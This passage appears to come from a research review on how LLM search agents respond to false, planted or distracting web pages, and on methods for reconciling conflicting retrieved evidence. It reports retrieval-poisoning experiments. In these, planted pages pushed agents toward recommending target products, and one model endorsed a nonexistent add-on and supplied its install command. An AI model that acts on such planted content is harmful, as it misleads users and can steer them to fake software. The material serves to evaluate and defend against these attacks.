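| Condition | Right answers out of 100 | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 | 84.0% |
| General instruction to verify the answer and keep searching | 28 | 69.1% |
| Warning that summaries may be wrong, with an instruction to check them against records | 67 | 19.8% |
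| Rule that the answer must cite at least two independent records | 64 | 21.0% |
| One chain of records replaced by a page that states the true answer | 63 | 35.8% |
| All the task's records supplied at once, with no searching | 91 | 8 of 100 tasks |

The general instruction helped, but the agent still got 72 tasks wrong. The two specific prompts did much better because they told the agent in advance to expect a summary that conflicts with records. A developer who doesn't know what kind of false page to expect can't write such a prompt, and the researchers present these two as a measure of what GPT-5.4 can recover, not as a fair test of a defence. The results with these prompts do show that the model could check the false answer in most of the tasks where it had failed to.

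The last row bears most directly on repeated retrieval. When GPT-5.4 received all the records at once, it got every task right without the false page and 91 right with it. When it searched for the records itself as an agent, it got 81 right without the false page and 12 with it. Because it got only nine tasks wrong when it had all the records and the false page, it must have got at least 59 of the 68 tasks on which the agent had switched right. A single pass over complete evidence therefore did much better than repeated retrieval. In the chemistry study, where nothing in the supplied passages contradicted the right answer, repeated retrieval did better.

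The comparison shows that the model could mostly resolve the contradiction when it had all the records, but that repeated retrieval seldom found them all. It doesn't show that a single search is better than several, because someone had already collected the records, and one search that returned five documents could not have found them all.

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) also found that agents can retrieve more of the relevant documents without a clear gain in accuracy. They tested two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, and began each conversation with a wrong answer that the model itself had given earlier. When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the share of answer-bearing documents that the agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, a difference well within chance.

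Even with the right page placed at the top of the first results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. When Pagadala and colleagues instead placed the decisive passage in the context, accuracy was 51.0 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron than with a passage that didn't settle the question. These comparisons cover only 25 or 26 questions per model.

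In 19 of its 51 runs with the decisive passage, Nemotron kept searching until its 20 rounds ran out and then returned no answer. It was also the model most affected by its own earlier mistakes. With searching switched off and the right answer in the supplied passages, a confident wrong answer earlier in the conversation lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16.1 points, while three other models lost 2 points or less.

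### Why a larger search budget may not help

*DRNoise* includes a mathematical model of early stopping. Suppose an agent has come across a false answer and needs $m$ more pieces of evidence to refute it. Before each one, there is a probability $s$ that it stops searching and gives the false answer. If every search brings the next piece, and the agent always answers correctly once it has them all, the probability of a false answer is

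$$P(\text{false}) = 1 - (1-s)^m$$

The agent must continue $m$ times in a row to avoid the false answer, and it continues each time with probability $1-s$, so it gives the false answer with probability $1-(1-s)^m$. If it stops 20% of the time and needs three pieces of evidence, that probability is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

The formula doesn't include the number of searches the agent is allowed. The limit has to be high enough for the agent to collect the three pieces, but raising it from ten to a thousand leaves the result at 49%, because the agent stops searching once it has answered. GPT-5.4 stopped after an average of 4.5 searches, far below its limit.

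Real searches often bring nothing new. Let $p$ be the probability that a search produces the next piece. With no limit on searches, the chance that the agent collects all the evidence before it stops becomes

$$\left(\frac{(1-s)\,p}{s + (1-s)\,p}\right)^m$$

The fraction is the chance that, at a given stage, the agent makes progress before it gives up. If $p$ is 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, the fraction is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, so the agent refutes the false answer 30% of the time and repeats it 70% of the time. It would repeat the false answer 80% of the time with a limit of five searches and 71% with a limit of ten, so raising the limit helps at first and then hardly at all.

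The model also allows for agents that see the refutation and ignore it. If an agent does this with probability $\varepsilon$, the first formula becomes $1 - (1-\varepsilon)(1-s)^m$. GPT-5.4 gave the false answer on 8% of tasks when it had every record. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.08$ raises the 49% to 53%.

These results rest on several assumptions. The records must be true, and each fact must count only for what it establishes. In every situation the agent might reach before it has the refutation, its chance of stopping must be at most $s$ and its chance of making progress at least $p$. An agent that never looks for the right records has a $p$ of zero, so the formula guarantees nothing for it. The 49% also assumes that an agent that stops early always gives the false answer, but a real agent might abstain or answer correctly from partial evidence.

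The result is therefore the highest rate of false answers possible for agents that meet these conditions. The researchers construct an artificial agent that reaches it even though it answers perfectly when there is no false page. They did not estimate $s$, $p$ or $m$ for any real model, so the formula is more useful as a guide to what to change than as a prediction. Halving the chance of stopping from 20% to 10% cuts the maximum rate of false answers from 49% to 27%, which no increase in the budget could do. But an agent also has to stop at some point, as Nemotron's empty answers show.

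### False conclusions in research reports

The *DRNoise* tasks have short answers, but deep research agents write long reports, so a false claim has to survive many rounds of searching, note-taking and drafting to reach the conclusions. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each run with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro.

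For each of 100 research tasks, they added documents supporting one false conclusion to the search results, then counted the reports that endorsed it, excluding those that only mentioned or refuted it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro graded the reports, and its decisions matched human labels on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

No report reached the false conclusion without the added documents. With one added document, 54.7% did, and with two to five the share rose only slightly, to between 58% and 61%.

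The time at which the documents entered the process mattered much more:

| When the false documents became available | Reports that endorsed the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Before the research began | 40.5% |
| While the agent was gathering evidence | 44.2% |
| Just before it wrote the final report | 85.5% |

When research continued after the agent encountered a false claim, the claim was only about half as likely to reach the conclusions. This is some of the best evidence that extra rounds of retrieval can protect against a false source. Zhu and colleagues suggest that later findings can challenge or displace the claim.

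Other explanations are possible, though. WebThinker compresses what it retrieves into notes, so an early document, true or false, may get lost, while one that arrives last is still fresh. If each round of research steadily corrected the error, the middle figure should also fall well between the other two, but it is close to the first. Even when the false document arrived at the start, about four in ten reports endorsed the false conclusion.

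The agents endorsed claims that their own underlying models had refuted when asked to check them one at a time. Before the experiment, five models with access to search, including the three that ran the agents, judged each document, and Zhu and colleagues kept only those that all five had found misleading. Hou and colleagues' models likewise noticed contradictions mainly when asked to.

Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow. Without them, 60–76% of reports endorsed the false conclusion, depending on the model. An instruction to treat retrieved claims as unverified until other evidence supported them lowered the range to 37–57%. A second agent that searched again and checked the finished report claim by claim lowered it to 20–58%. With both defences, the range was 15–62%.

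Intern-S1-Pro, at the upper end of that last range, did worse with both defences than with either alone. The checking agent searched the same collection as the first agent, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation. Searching again is a weak check on an earlier search if both draw on the same sources.

Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial system, endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. Zhu and colleagues could not alter its web search, so they supplied the documents as local files and left the web search on. A person who gives a system a file probably expects it to rely on that file, so these figures may be weaker evidence of how it treats pages it finds itself.

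### When many of the results are false

In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) tested agents when a large share of the search results is false, a harder case than a single false page. They replaced the search tool with a simulated one that returned one page per query, and controlled how often that page was true. Twelve systems answered 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, with up to 100 searches each.

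When half the pages were false, contradictions built up as the agents searched. Repeated searching could in principle resolve these, because the true pages drew on the same evidence and so agreed with one another, while the false pages did not necessarily agree. The table gives results for some of the systems, in percent, with the two sets of questions combined. "No answer" includes abstaining, running out of searches and failing to produce an answer in the required format. GPT-5-mini appears three times because the researchers ran it at three levels of reasoning effort.

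| System | Right, all pages true | Wrong, all pages true | Right, half false | Wrong, half false | No answer, half false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 71.0 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 18.8 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 81.0 | 12.0 | 68.2 | 17.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 63.2 | 3.8 | 40.8 | 4.8 | 54.5 |
| Search-R1 | 80.2 | 19.5 | 51.0 | 49.0 | 0.0 |
| DR-Tulu | 59.8 | 28.4 | 43.9 | 38.6 | 17.5 |

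Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained by rewarding correct answers, was about as accurate as GPT-5-mini at medium effort when every page was true. With half the pages false, its share of wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 49.0%, and it never abstained. Its reasoning almost never mentioned doubts about a page's quality. Its training may be the reason, though the two systems also differ in size and many other ways.

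GPT-5-mini at high effort searched the most and rarely gave a wrong answer, but it gave the fewest correct answers of the five. When half the pages were false, it used all 100 searches without answering in 53% of runs. More searching therefore made it less likely to answer, but no better at identifying the true pages. At medium effort, the same model searched less and its accuracy was 27 points higher.

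When every page was false, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still got 60% of the HotpotQA questions right, close to the 66% it got with no search tool. But hardly any system got BrowseComp-Plus questions right, because models don't know those answers from training. Some of the apparent resistance to false pages in the table therefore comes from what the models learned in training.

Rousseau and colleagues also propose a score that gives partial credit for not answering when the evidence is bad. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns 1 − ρ, where ρ is the product of the shares of pages that were trustworthy, relevant and true. If half the pages are false but all are trustworthy and relevant, abstaining earns 0.5. Running out of searches earns the same credit as abstaining. GPT-5-mini at high effort had the best score of all, 0.96, in the worst conditions, but mostly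 by searching until it hit the limit. A user would probably prefer a short statement that the sources are unreliable.

The simulation is simpler than a real search in some relevant ways. An agent never saw two contradictory pages in the same set of results, and some of the false pages were absurd, such as one that described Debussy as a 17th-century composer. The pages meant to be true were also not always accurate, and human annotators found a factual error in 13 of 69 judgements of them.

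### Agents that endorse planted pages

Some false pages on the open web exist to sell something. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology that called for recommending a product or service. They replaced one to three of the ten Google results with pages promoting a target product or service and left the rest unchanged. An answer failed if it recommended the target.

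The failure rate averaged 13.4% across several kinds of manipulation. Among models, it ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. It depended more on the model than on the subject of the question or the kind of manipulation.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini resisted best but averaged only 2.3 and 1.4 searches, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.9 and failed 9.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that Claude often pointed out that some results looked coordinated and then answered from the others, so it reconciled the sources with few extra searches. They suspect that GPT-5.4-mini relied more on what it had learned in training, which would protect it only on familiar subjects.

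A further test supports that suspicion. Researchers asked models about add-ons for AI agents, a new field in which a model's memory is little help. When three planted pages recommended an add-on that didn't exist, GPT-5.4-mini endorsed it in all ten cases and gave the command to install it. Claude refused all ten. But when the researchers planted nothing, Claude also rejected true pages, denying in eight of ten cases that the real software was legitimate.

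Gemini 3 Flash failed 39% of the time with one planted page, 55% with two and 77% with three when the pages appeared to come from different sources. Repeating a single source made almost no difference, whereas in Schuster and colleagues' tests, repeated text alone swayed the models.

Chen and colleagues instructed three models to examine sources and cross-check claims, and all three failed less often. The failure rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. GPT-5.4-mini graded all the answers, including its own, but Claude Opus 4.7 checked a sample and agreed with every grade.

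### How far planted pages resemble the ordinary web

All these experiments measure what happens after an agent encounters a false page, not how often it encounters one. The false page reached the agent in every *DRNoise* run with GPT-5.4, and Chen and colleagues' first search always returned the planted pages. Ordinary searches may return false pages much less often, and misinformation was rare in CONFLICTS.

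*The Synthetic Web* (2026) gave agents and people the same test, which helps check whether agents fail only because the false pages would fool anyone. Both searched an invented world containing thousands of true articles, and in one condition a single false article always came first in the results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%. People using the same search tool, with no knowledge of the invented world, fell only from 98% to 93%, so the other articles did contain enough information to expose the false one. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

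Distractors are probably more common on the web than false pages, but they harm search agents less. In *Lazy Grounding* (2026), adding these true pages lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on average across 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Tongyi Deep Research lost the most, falling from 69.3% to 52.0% on one benchmark, where Gemini 3 Flash lost 3.3 points. The added pages appeared in both agents' search results in all 100 runs the researchers examined, but Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs and Gemini in only 2.

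The designs differ in what an agent could set against the added pages, which probably explains much of the spread in the results.

| Study | What the agent could set against the added pages | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| *DRNoise* | Scattered true records, none of which states the answer | Four strong models lost 66 to 88 points |
| *The Synthetic Web* | Thousands of true articles about an invented world | GPT-5 lost 47 points |
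| Zhu and colleagues | Ordinary web results | 54.7% of reports endorsed a false conclusion after one document |
| Chen and colleagues | Seven to nine real results out of ten, and knowledge from training | 0% to 31.4% of answers recommended the target |
| *Lazy Grounding* | The agent's usual search results; the added pages were true | Average loss of 5.9 points |

*DRNoise* is the most severe because the false answer is stated outright and the true one has to be worked out. Web pages often state the true answer too, and when the researchers added such a page, GPT-5.4's right answers rose from 12 to 63. The model switched its answer on 54% of tasks when the false claim came from an anonymous forum post, compared with 84% when it came from the trade review. The drops of 66 to 88 points therefore apply to questions like those in an audit or an investigation, where the answer has to be worked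 out from records and the only plain statement of it may be wrong. They are too pessimistic for questions that many reliable pages answer directly.

The football question is closer to the condition with a direct true page, since the 2026 match report names Spain as plainly as the older article names Argentina. Even in that condition, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer on 29 of the 81 tasks it could otherwise do. But the *DRNoise* review was already false on its stated date, whereas the article about Argentina is only out of date. A visible date would give an agent a reason to prefer the newer report.

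## Methods that compare the conflicting documents directly

In *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4 could usually reject the false page when it had all the records. Once the evidence is in the context, extra model calls may therefore be more useful for comparing the conflicting documents than for searching further. The model can use the comparison to decide which documents to believe, or whether to report several answers.

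A prompt can instruct a model to compare the conflicting documents, as the *DRNoise* warning about summaries and Cattan and colleagues' prompts about the type of conflict did. Schuster and colleagues instead trained a model to discount repeated text. Other methods add steps between the search and the answer. Their designers mostly compared them with other ways of using the same documents, so there is little direct evidence on whether they work better than searching again.

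### Grouping documents by agreement

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, treat the model's memory as one more document. Their method has three steps:

1. The model writes a passage about the question from memory, or none if it has nothing reliable to add.
2. It sorts this passage and the retrieved ones into groups that agree, and drops the irrelevant ones. Each passage carries a label showing whether it came from memory or from the search.
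3. It proposes an answer for each group with a level of confidence, then gives the answer it considers most reliable.

In one example, the model was asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks* and wrongly answered Zachary Levi from memory. One retrieved passage also named Levi, four named Jason Lee and five were irrelevant. The model gave Lee 95% confidence and Levi 25%, and correctly answered Lee.

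Wang and colleagues tested Astute RAG on about 1,000 questions with ten Google results each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, got 54.5% right from memory, 55.5% with ordinary RAG and 61.7% with Astute RAG. On 19.2% of the questions, either the answer from memory or the ordinary RAG answer was right, but not both. The answer from memory was right in 47.4% of these cases and the ordinary RAG answer in 52.6%, so always choosing the same one would be right only about half the time. Astute RAG chose correctly in about 80% of them, which accounts for 19.2 × (0.80 − 0.526) ≈ 5.3 points of its 6.2-point gain over ordinary RAG.

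Most of the benefit therefore came from checking the documents against the model's memory. Like Setiawan's check, this fails when the memory is out of date. On the football question, the method would group an outdated passage from memory with the old articles about Argentina and leave the 2026 match report in a group by itself. The model might still prefer the report because of its date, but the method treats agreement between sources as a reason for confidence, and here that agreement would support the wrong answer.

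### One model instance per document

MADAM-RAG (2025) keeps the documents apart instead of grouping them. Each retrieved document goes to its own agent, a copy of the model that at first sees only the question and that document. The agents then debate:

1. Each agent answers from its document and explains its reasoning.
2. In the next round, each agent also sees the other agents' responses and may revise its answer.
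3. The debate stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.
4. An aggregator, which is another call to the model, compares the agents' answers and explanations and writes the final response.

These rounds retrieve nothing new. One example in the system's prompts is the question of what year Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a scientist with the same name, a third wrongly gives 1998 for the player, and the last gives no year. The correct answer is both 1963 and 1956.

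The designers also built RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions that mixes these problems. On average, a question has 2.2 correct answers and 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a correct answer, 0.6 support a wrong one and 1.1 are irrelevant. A response counts as right only if it includes every correct answer and no wrong one. They also used 1,000 questions each from FaithEval, where altered documents contradict the only right answer, and AmbigDocs, where several people or things share a name. The table gives the percentage of right responses.

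| Model and test | No documents | All documents in one prompt | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, FaithEval | 26.7 | 27.3 | 37.1 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AmbigDocs | 4.3 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, RAMDocs | 5.8 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, FaithEval | 26.4 | 38.5 | 44.6 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, AmbigDocs | 1.8 | 41.2 | 39.8 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, RAMDocs | 4.2 | 20.6 | 20.8 | 26.4 |
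| GPT-4o-mini, FaithEval | 31.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AmbigDocs | 1.0 | 51.5 | 15.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, RAMDocs | 2.5 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG scored highest in every comparison, but its lead shrank when ambiguity, false documents and irrelevant ones occurred together. With Llama on RAMDocs, it beat the single prompt by 1.8 points, or nine questions out of 500, which could be chance. Astute RAG helped on FaithEval, where each question has one right answer. On AmbigDocs it did worse than the single prompt with all three models, although the version tested there asked the model for all correct answers. Sorting documents into rival groups may lead a model to reject answers that are also right.

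Tests with Llama separated the effects of debate and aggregation. Without the aggregator, the system joined all the agents' answers, and going from one round of debate to three raised accuracy on FaithEval by 21.1 points. On RAMDocs, the same change raised F1 by only 3.6 points. F1 here balances including the correct answers against leaving out wrong ones. Adding the aggregator after a single round raised F1 by 8.8 points, from 59.8 to 68.6. With the aggregator in place, the share of given answers that were correct barely changed over three rounds, from 67.4% to 68.6%. Debate probably had a large effect on FaithEval because the answers were joined, so one agent that kept its false answer would make the combined answer wrong unless the others persuaded it.

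Two controlled tests used 200 questions each, all with two correct answers. In the first, one document supported one answer, while the number supporting the other rose from one to three. The single prompt's score fell by up to 8% because it increasingly left out the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG's score fell less. In the second test, one document supported each correct answer, and one to three added documents gave the same false answer. The scores of the single prompt and Astute RAG fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell but stayed the highest throughout.

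Debate is weak against errors that the agents share. All the agents are copies of one model, so they have the same gaps in memory. Three copies of a false page also produce three agents that agree. The prompt gives each agent a document's text without separate details of its source or date, so an agent defending an undated passage about Argentina would be as well equipped as one defending the match report. Debate also takes a lot of computation, with up to 17 agent calls for an average RAMDocs question, plus the aggregator's calls.

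### Estimating how much the sources disagree

A system can measure the disagreement between documents and use the result to decide how to respond, instead of having the model reach an answer through argument. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) uses a small model to score how strongly each passage supports each candidate answer. If there are $M$ candidates and a passage's scores add up to $E$, the belief assigned to an answer based on that passage is the answer's score divided by $E + M$. The remaining $M/(E+M)$ is unassigned, so almost all the belief is unassigned when a passage is irrelevant.

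Suppose an old article scores 8 for Argentina and 0 for Spain. With two candidates, its belief in Argentina is 8/10 = 0.8, and 0.2 is unassigned. The match report has the same numbers for Spain. When the system combines two passages, it calculates their uncertainty as

$$U = h + \lambda K$$

Here $h$ is the product of the unassigned parts, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and $K$ is the product of the beliefs in incompatible answers, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The setting $\lambda$, 0.6 by default, controls how much of the conflict counts as uncertainty. The uncertainty is therefore 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 ≈ 0.42, and the two answers share the rest equally. The system answers directly when the uncertainty is below 0.35, reports that the sources disagree when it is from 0.35 to 0.65, and abstains when it is higher. The classical rule for combining such evidence discards the conflicting part and rescales what is left, which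 would give an uncertainty of 0.04/0.36 ≈ 0.11. The system would then answer directly, with no reason to prefer either team.

The system combines any further passages one at a time. If we add a second copy of the old article, the formula gives results that depend on the order:

| Order of the passages | Uncertainty | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Spain | 0.42 | Reports the disagreement |
| Argentina, Spain, Argentina | 0.22 | Answers "Argentina" |
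| Argentina, Argentina, Spain | 0.47 | Reports the disagreement |

The method treats every passage as independent and equally reliable, so a repeated page can turn off the warning. Hossain and colleagues leave source credibility to future work.

They tested the system with Llama 3 models against ordinary RAG and their own version of Corrective RAG, on a part of the CRAG benchmark where the retrieved evidence is unreliable or contradictory. The system made an unsupported or contradicted statement in 34.8% of responses, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG and 68.4% for ordinary RAG. It handled the conflict properly in 51.2% of responses, compared with 35.2% and 12.1%. On standard CRAG questions, the system and Corrective RAG were about equally accurate. The gains on unreliable or contradictory evidence are among the few signs that reconciliation can do more than corrective retrieval.

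However, a response handles the conflict "properly" here if it acknowledges the disagreement, summarizes the competing claims and avoids committing too strongly to one answer. That standard suits open questions, but on the football question a plain, correct "Spain" would fail while "the sources disagree" would pass. The new system also abstained more often, in 39.2% of cases compared with 25.1%, but this alone may not explain the fall in errors. When Hossain and colleagues raised the two thresholds, abstentions fell to 28.4% and unsupported responses to 32.1%, although they had expected a trade-off between the two.

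### Keeping the evidence that doesn't fit

Another approach keeps a running record of evidence on both sides. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (Dong, Lin and Ding, 2026) turns each retrieved document into a short entry with a summary, any relevant extract, a confidence score and a label of supportive, contextual or irrelevant, and keeps all the entries in one pool across rounds. A model then checks the pool for gaps, contradictions among the supportive entries and search directions that have been useless, and writes the next query accordingly. After the last round, the model can decline to answer.

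With GPT-4.1-mini and up to five rounds, this system answered 65.1% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions correctly, compared with 40.4% for ordinary RAG and 48.7% for IRCoT. Leaving the irrelevant entries out of the pool lowered accuracy to 60.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and from 49.5% to 45.0% on ASQA, whose questions need longer answers. Replacing the structured entries with raw text lowered accuracy more, to 56.9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 35.3% on ASQA.

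Dong and colleagues call the irrelevant entries "negative evidence", meaning documents that don't help rather than documents that oppose an answer. A false page that answers the question would count as supportive. The system could notice that the page contradicts another supportive entry, but it would respond by searching again. Dong and colleagues added only irrelevant documents as noise, which made up as much as 70% of the results and hardly lowered the scores. The experiment therefore supports keeping a record of failed searches, but doesn't test whether the pool helps a model reject a false source.

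### Voting over several runs

Running a system several times and taking the most common answer removes errors that vary from run to run. If each of three independent runs gives the same wrong answer with probability $q$, and is otherwise right, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3$$

When each run has a 30% chance of error ($q = 0.3$), voting lowers the error rate to about 22%. But if a false page misleads each run 80% of the time, roughly the rate at which GPT-5.4 switched its answer in *DRNoise*, voting raises the error rate to about 90%. If all the runs make the same errors, voting doesn't change the error rate.

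*Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting* (Xie and Sun, 2026) describes a method that votes among answers generated from the same documents. Three copies of Llama 3.1 8B each write a query, the system pools everything they retrieve, and three copies answer from the whole pool, so a false page in the pool reaches all three. In tests on 500 questions per dataset, the method raised the share of exactly correct answers from 14.8% to 28.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 25.8% to 29.8% on HotpotQA, both multi-hop datasets. IRCoT reached 22.8% and 25.2%. On three datasets of mostly single-fact questions, the voting method scored within 1.3 points of ordinary RAG. This suggests that the extra queries helped more than the vote, though Xie and Sun didn't test the two separately.

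Votes can also be weighted, commonly by the probability the model gave to its own words, but *Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026) found that this works poorly for search agents. An agent gives a high probability to words it copies from a retrieved document, whether or not the document is right. In the median run, 93% of the agent's content words also appeared in what it had retrieved. Confidence measured this way was almost as high on questions where all eight runs were wrong as on easy ones.

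Kook and colleagues instead weight each run by how well its retrieved text supports its answer:

$$w = \max_{d} \frac{\text{words of the answer that appear in document } d}{\text{words of the answer}}$$

The answer is the agent's full final written response. The system adds up the weights for each distinct answer. If five runs produce X with a weight of 0.5 each and three produce Y with a weight of 0.9 each, the system selects Y, because its total is 2.7 and X's is 2.5.

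On 830 hard search questions from BrowseComp-Plus, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch was right 51.6% of the time in a single run. With eight runs per question, simple majority voting was right on 62.0%, confidence-weighted voting on 65.7% and support-weighted voting on 71.1%. Most of support weighting's advantage over confidence weighting came from 122 questions that only one or two runs had got right. On these, support weighting chose the right answer 84.4% of the time and confidence weighting 49.2%. Across five agents and four benchmarks, support weighting was the best of these voting methods or tied for best in every case.

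At least one of the eight runs was right on 616 of the 830 questions, and support weighting picked the right answer on 590 of them. No vote among the runs could have answered the other 214 correctly. On 24 of the 26 questions where a run was right but support weighting chose a wrong answer, a wrong run had found documents on the right topic and drawn a false conclusion from them. Kook and colleagues call these answers "well-grounded but wrong".

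The method rewards finding relevant documents, which helps when most runs miss them. It doesn't check whether the documents are true, and Kook and colleagues warn that a corpus with planted falsehoods would raise the scores of runs that copy from it. The *DRNoise* tasks would be especially hard for this method, because only the false page contains an explicit answer.

### Giving the model information about its sources

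All these methods let the model judge reliability mainly from the text or from agreement. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether information about the publisher helps. Its dataset, CONFACT, has 611 claims for which Google returned both supporting and refuting pages. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism, for which the results included conflicting pages from the BBC and Iran's Mehr News Agency.

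The researchers used publisher ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check to filter out unreliable sources before ranking, to adjust the ranking, or to add a description of the publisher to each paragraph the model read. The table gives accuracy and then macro-F1, which gives true and false claims equal weight.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| No source information | 71.4 / 66.1 | 77.6 / 70.8 |
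| Filtering out unreliable sources | 71.5 / 66.3 | 77.7 / 71.0 |
| Adjusting the ranking | 67.8 / 62.8 | 75.1 / 67.8 |
| Adding descriptions | 73.2 / 68.0 | 79.9 / 73.1 |
| Adding descriptions, answering from each paragraph, then combining | 76.8 / 68.4 | 66.6 / 64.5 |
| Majority vote over paragraphs, no source information | 79.9 / 46.0 | 79.5 / 45.8 |

Majority voting looks accurate only because 486 of the 611 claims are false. Answering "no" every time would give 79.5% accuracy, exactly Mistral's result. The low F1 shows that voting almost never labeled a true claim as true.

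Filtering made little difference, and adjusting the ranking made the answers worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that a credible publisher may not have the most useful page, and that compressing a description into one score loses information. Adding descriptions to the prompt helped a little. They report a 10-point F1 gain for Llama, but when the kind of prompt stayed the same, adding descriptions changed F1 by between −2.7 and +3.2 points, depending on the model and prompt. That range excludes one comparison whose baseline figure looks like a misprint. Answering from each paragraph separately and then combining the results, a simpler method similar to MADAM-RAG but without the debate, helped Llama but lowered Mistral's F1 by 6 points.

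Publisher ratings also can't settle every conflict. They wouldn't help with the football question, since a reliable newspaper may have published both the 2023 article about Argentina and the 2026 report of Spain's win.

### Conflicts that vanish between agents

A system can compare conflicting documents only if it brings them together. Search systems increasingly split a large job among several agents, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, found that this can keep the conflicting documents apart. They used 11 legal tasks in which agents review a company's documents and report warning signs, and planted 73 conflicts by changing a figure in some documents but not in others. One agent might read one figure for annual revenue while another read a different figure for the same year.

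GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every task twice under three arrangements, all with the same budget. Either one agent did everything, a lead agent could delegate reading to workers, or the lead had to delegate and could not open the documents itself. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that reached each stage.

| Arrangement | Agents read both figures | Lead had both figures | Report flagged the conflict |
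|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.2 | 50.2 | 16.2 |
| Delegation optional | 62.8 | 54.8 | 24.2 |
| Delegation required | 68.7 | 24.4 | 13.2 |

With required delegation, the agents together read more of the evidence but flagged fewer conflicts. Workers had read both figures in 301 cases but reported both in only 106. A worker that sees one plausible revenue figure has no reason to mention it, because the contradicting figure is in another worker's documents. MADAM-RAG is less exposed to this problem because the user's question directs every agent to the same fact, whereas in a document review nobody has asked about the figure in advance.

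When one worker happened to read both figures, the system flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, compared with 22.5% for a single agent on the same cases. When different workers read them, the system flagged 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for the single agent. When the lead received both figures, it flagged 72.2% of conflicts if one worker had reported both and 17.1% if different workers had reported them. These comparisons group cases by what the agents happened to read, so some of the gap may reflect easier conflicts.

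The best arrangement let the lead agent delegate, assign overlapping documents and read the sources itself. Worker reports can't explain all of its advantage, because with each of the two GPT models, workers reported both figures for only one conflict in 146 observations. Even a single agent with both figures in its context usually failed to mention the conflict. It read both sides of 50.2% of all conflicts but flagged only 16.2%.
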